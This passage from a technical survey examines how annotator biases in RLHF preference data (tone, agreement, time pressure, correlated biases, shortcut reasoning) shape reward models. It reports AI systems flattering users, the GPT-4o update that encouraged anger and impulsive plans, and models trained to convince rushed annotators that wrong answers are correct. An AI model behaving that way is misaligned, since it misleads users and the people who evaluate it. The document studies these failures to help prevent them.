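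A team can measure length in every pair and correct for it, but a confident tone is harder to correct for because it affects which mistakes annotators notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer cautiously or with authority, without showing annotators these instructions. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, and another ticked specific errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

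Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more confident.

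An overall score can hide factual mistakes, so a natural remedy is to collect a separate score for each quality. In an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. With a separate accuracy score, a team can decide for itself how much accuracy should count, as Fine-Grained RLHF did with its weighted rewards.

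But the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive responses were already answering a separate question about facts. Their judgement on one question also affected their answers to others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. A separate accuracy score is therefore only as reliable as the annotator's means of checking facts. Splitting responses into claims, as DxHF does, might reduce the influence of tone, but nobody has tested this.

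The evidence that training amplifies confidence is limited. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. The two models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They fitted a formula to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

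Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, though not always the best. Even the strongest features changed a response's chance of being preferred by only about six percentage points, equivalent to a score gap of 0.24. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user said they liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, though some sycophancy was present before this stage. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N selection from another model, repeated mistakes became less common. Optimisation doesn't always amplify a tendency in the labels, because that tendency competes with everything else the reward model has learned.

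In another experiment, crowdworkers chose between a response that convincingly supported a common misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, so annotators who can search should do better. The way a correction is written also seems to matter. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time, but above an explained one at most 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. The bare corrections gave no details, so length may explain part of this gap. If annotators only see bare corrections beside persuasive sycophantic responses, their choices may teach the reward model to favour sycophancy.

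Later research found a weaker and more uneven pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with users, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
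|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these effects weak and note that many occur where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user is right. With ties excluded, though, HH-RLHF annotators chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time, which is more than the 55% in the length example. A small average effect in the labels therefore isn't reassuring by itself. The researchers did not train models on the labels, so their results don't show how much of the effect would survive or grow in training.

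Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differed most clearly on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. The more agreeable response led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, where the responses were deliberately varied. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the collection method may not explain the whole difference.

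Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed how the wording of criteria can encourage agreement. They had a language model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of these criteria rewarded responses for validating the user's views. They then trained a small language model using a judge model that applied these criteria. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher with criteria that emphasised the values than with criteria that emphasised their opposites, and after 1,000 steps it was 2.95 points higher. The researchers had chosen the 20 values because these seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Guidelines for human annotators could have a similar fault if they call for "supportive" answers without covering what to do when the user is wrong.

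### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the clicks.

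A thumbs-up is an unusually risky label for preference training. The person giving it is rating a response to their own opinion, sees no alternative response, and may have no reason to check the answer. An annotator comparing two responses at least sees that another answer was possible.

OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with some users had given good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. The trial measured whether users liked the new version, and the extra reward had trained the model for something close to that. This is a larger example of an evaluation favouring the feedback format that matches it.

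### Approval under time pressure

Annotators can also approve wrong answers because they don't have time to find the mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had a limited time to judge answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model no better at the tasks, but it made the model better at convincing people that its outputs were correct, and they became more likely to accept wrong answers.

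To notice the problem, a team needs questions with verified answers so it can plot approval and correctness separately during training. If the gap between them widens, annotators need more time or better tools, or the team should reward correctness directly where software can check it.

The experiment on misconceptions suggests what perfect checking could achieve. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic and selected the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%. In those remaining cases, all the samples must have been untruthful, so better judging could not have helped. Asking for truthful answers in the reward model's input also reduced sycophancy, but much less than the ideal judge did.

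### When good answers carry a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that even when annotators judge correctly, their labels can amplify a bias if the better responses also tend to show that bias. This can happen because the model being trained usually generates the responses that annotators compare.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write two kinds of response to prompts containing the phrase "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject. The other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each prompt, and they made a preference pair from the best and the worst.

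Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. To check whether people would choose the same way, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 annotators, who each picked the best and worst of four responses for 50 prompts. The team dropped seven invalid answers. Of the remaining 993 prompts, only the best response mentioned AI in 36.05%, and only the worst did in 1.31%.

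These annotators were right to reject the responses without the keyword, which often told users to do something harmful. But a preference pair doesn't record why a response won, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as the quality. When the researchers gave it pairs with similar content, it scored the version that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time. In a similar test, GPT-4.1, which had supplied the training labels, preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time.

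Training then amplified the bias. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-N selection also increased nine other biases, including promotion of Nike and claims that one sex is superior.

The effect depended on how strongly the bias correlated with quality. Best-of-16 raised the share of biased responses from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than the others, but didn't raise it when both kinds were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues also used the contaminated labels to train two other models, both small, that had no link between the keyword and quality. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A team that reuses a public preference dataset could inherit such a bias without knowing it.

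Fixing this after collection meant smaller gains in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, limited the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of responses, but the language models trained with them beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third method, WARM, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword spread to every response. Collecting new labels and retraining over five rounds eventually slowed both the bias and the gain in quality. Best-of-N selection made the keyword more common even with reward models that penalized it, because the responses containing it were actually better.

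The result for equally good responses suggests acting earlier. A team could draw candidates from several unrelated models, or edit good responses to remove a suspicious feature and have annotators compare the two versions. Neither remedy was tested. It is also unclear how often a model develops such a strong link between quality and an unwanted feature unless someone trains it to.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

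If a preference pair doesn't record why a response won, a team can ask annotators for the reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether collecting reasons makes better reward models. They used GPT-5 to split the written explanations in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset into short, specific reasons. They then had language models list their own reasons for choosing a response, and measured the share of human reasons that appeared in the list.

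In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100. Annotators preferred response B because A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although they noted that B omitted a required idea. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and gave three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but gave none of them. It praised B's emoji and a label saying the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. Across the dataset, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched people's only about half as well.

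Wang and colleagues found that training a reward model only to choose the right response made the reasons it gave worse. The match with human reasons fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They call this "deceptive alignment", but their evidence shows shortcuts that happen to predict the label, not any intention to deceive.

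The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for how well the reasons matched, so a reward model could no longer score well by choosing correctly for unrelated reasons. The change raised the match to 37.2% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. They compared the two reward models on separate benchmarks and used each to train a language model.

| Measure | Trained on choices only | Trained on choices and reasons |
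|---|---|---|
| Reward model, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Reward model, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Language model, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Language model, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The gain in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the gain on hard prompts is not. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain limits and required elements that a reward model trained only on choices can easily miss.

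Free-form explanations did little for HelpSteer2's reward models, but the same kind of comment helped here once the researchers broke it into specific points. The reasoning benefit was smaller on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, where the match with human reasons rose from 23.9% to 25.3%. Wu's experiment with swapped responses also showed that people sometimes invent reasons, so a reward model can match an annotator's list of reasons without learning what drove the choice.

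### Fixing the labels or fixing the training

Most of these problems can be tackled both when a team collects the labels and when it uses them.

| Problem | At collection | After collection |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers win | State in the guidelines how length should count | Balance pairs by length, or adjust the reward |
| Confident answers hide errors | Score accuracy separately and supply sources | Give the accuracy score more weight |
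| Agreeable answers win | Include well-explained corrections, and use judges other than the user | Compare labels on valid and invalid claims, then reweight them |
| Annotators run out of time | Allow more time and provide tools | Reward verified answers where they exist |
| Quality and bias go together | Vary the source of the responses, or edit the bias out | Use a reward model built to ignore irrelevant features |
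| The reward model learns shortcuts | Collect short, specific reasons | Reward it for matching those reasons |

Few experiments compare the two columns directly. Singhal and colleagues tested many remedies for length, but only on existing labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of three datasets suggests that collection methods matter, but the datasets differed in too many other ways to isolate their effect. Written reasons have the best support, because Wang and colleagues compared the same pairs with and without them and also measured the effect in a language model. That remedy involves both columns, since someone has to collect the reasons before a reward model can learn from them.

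To compare preventing length bias with correcting it fairly, a team could have annotators judge the same pairs under two sets of guidelines, one with a rule about length and one without. The team would train one model on each set of labels, and a third on the labels collected without the rule after balancing them by length. Including the cost of the new labels would show which approach was cheaper.

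Until such tests exist, a team can look for annotators' habits in the preference data before training. The method that Sharma and colleagues used on Anthropic's data works on any set of preference pairs. A language model records how the responses in each pair differ, and a simple formula estimates how much each difference affects the choice. The team can then measure the same features in its own model's responses before and after training. If annotators preferred longer answers 55% of the time and the trained model's answers have doubled in length, the annotators' preference is the first possible cause to check.
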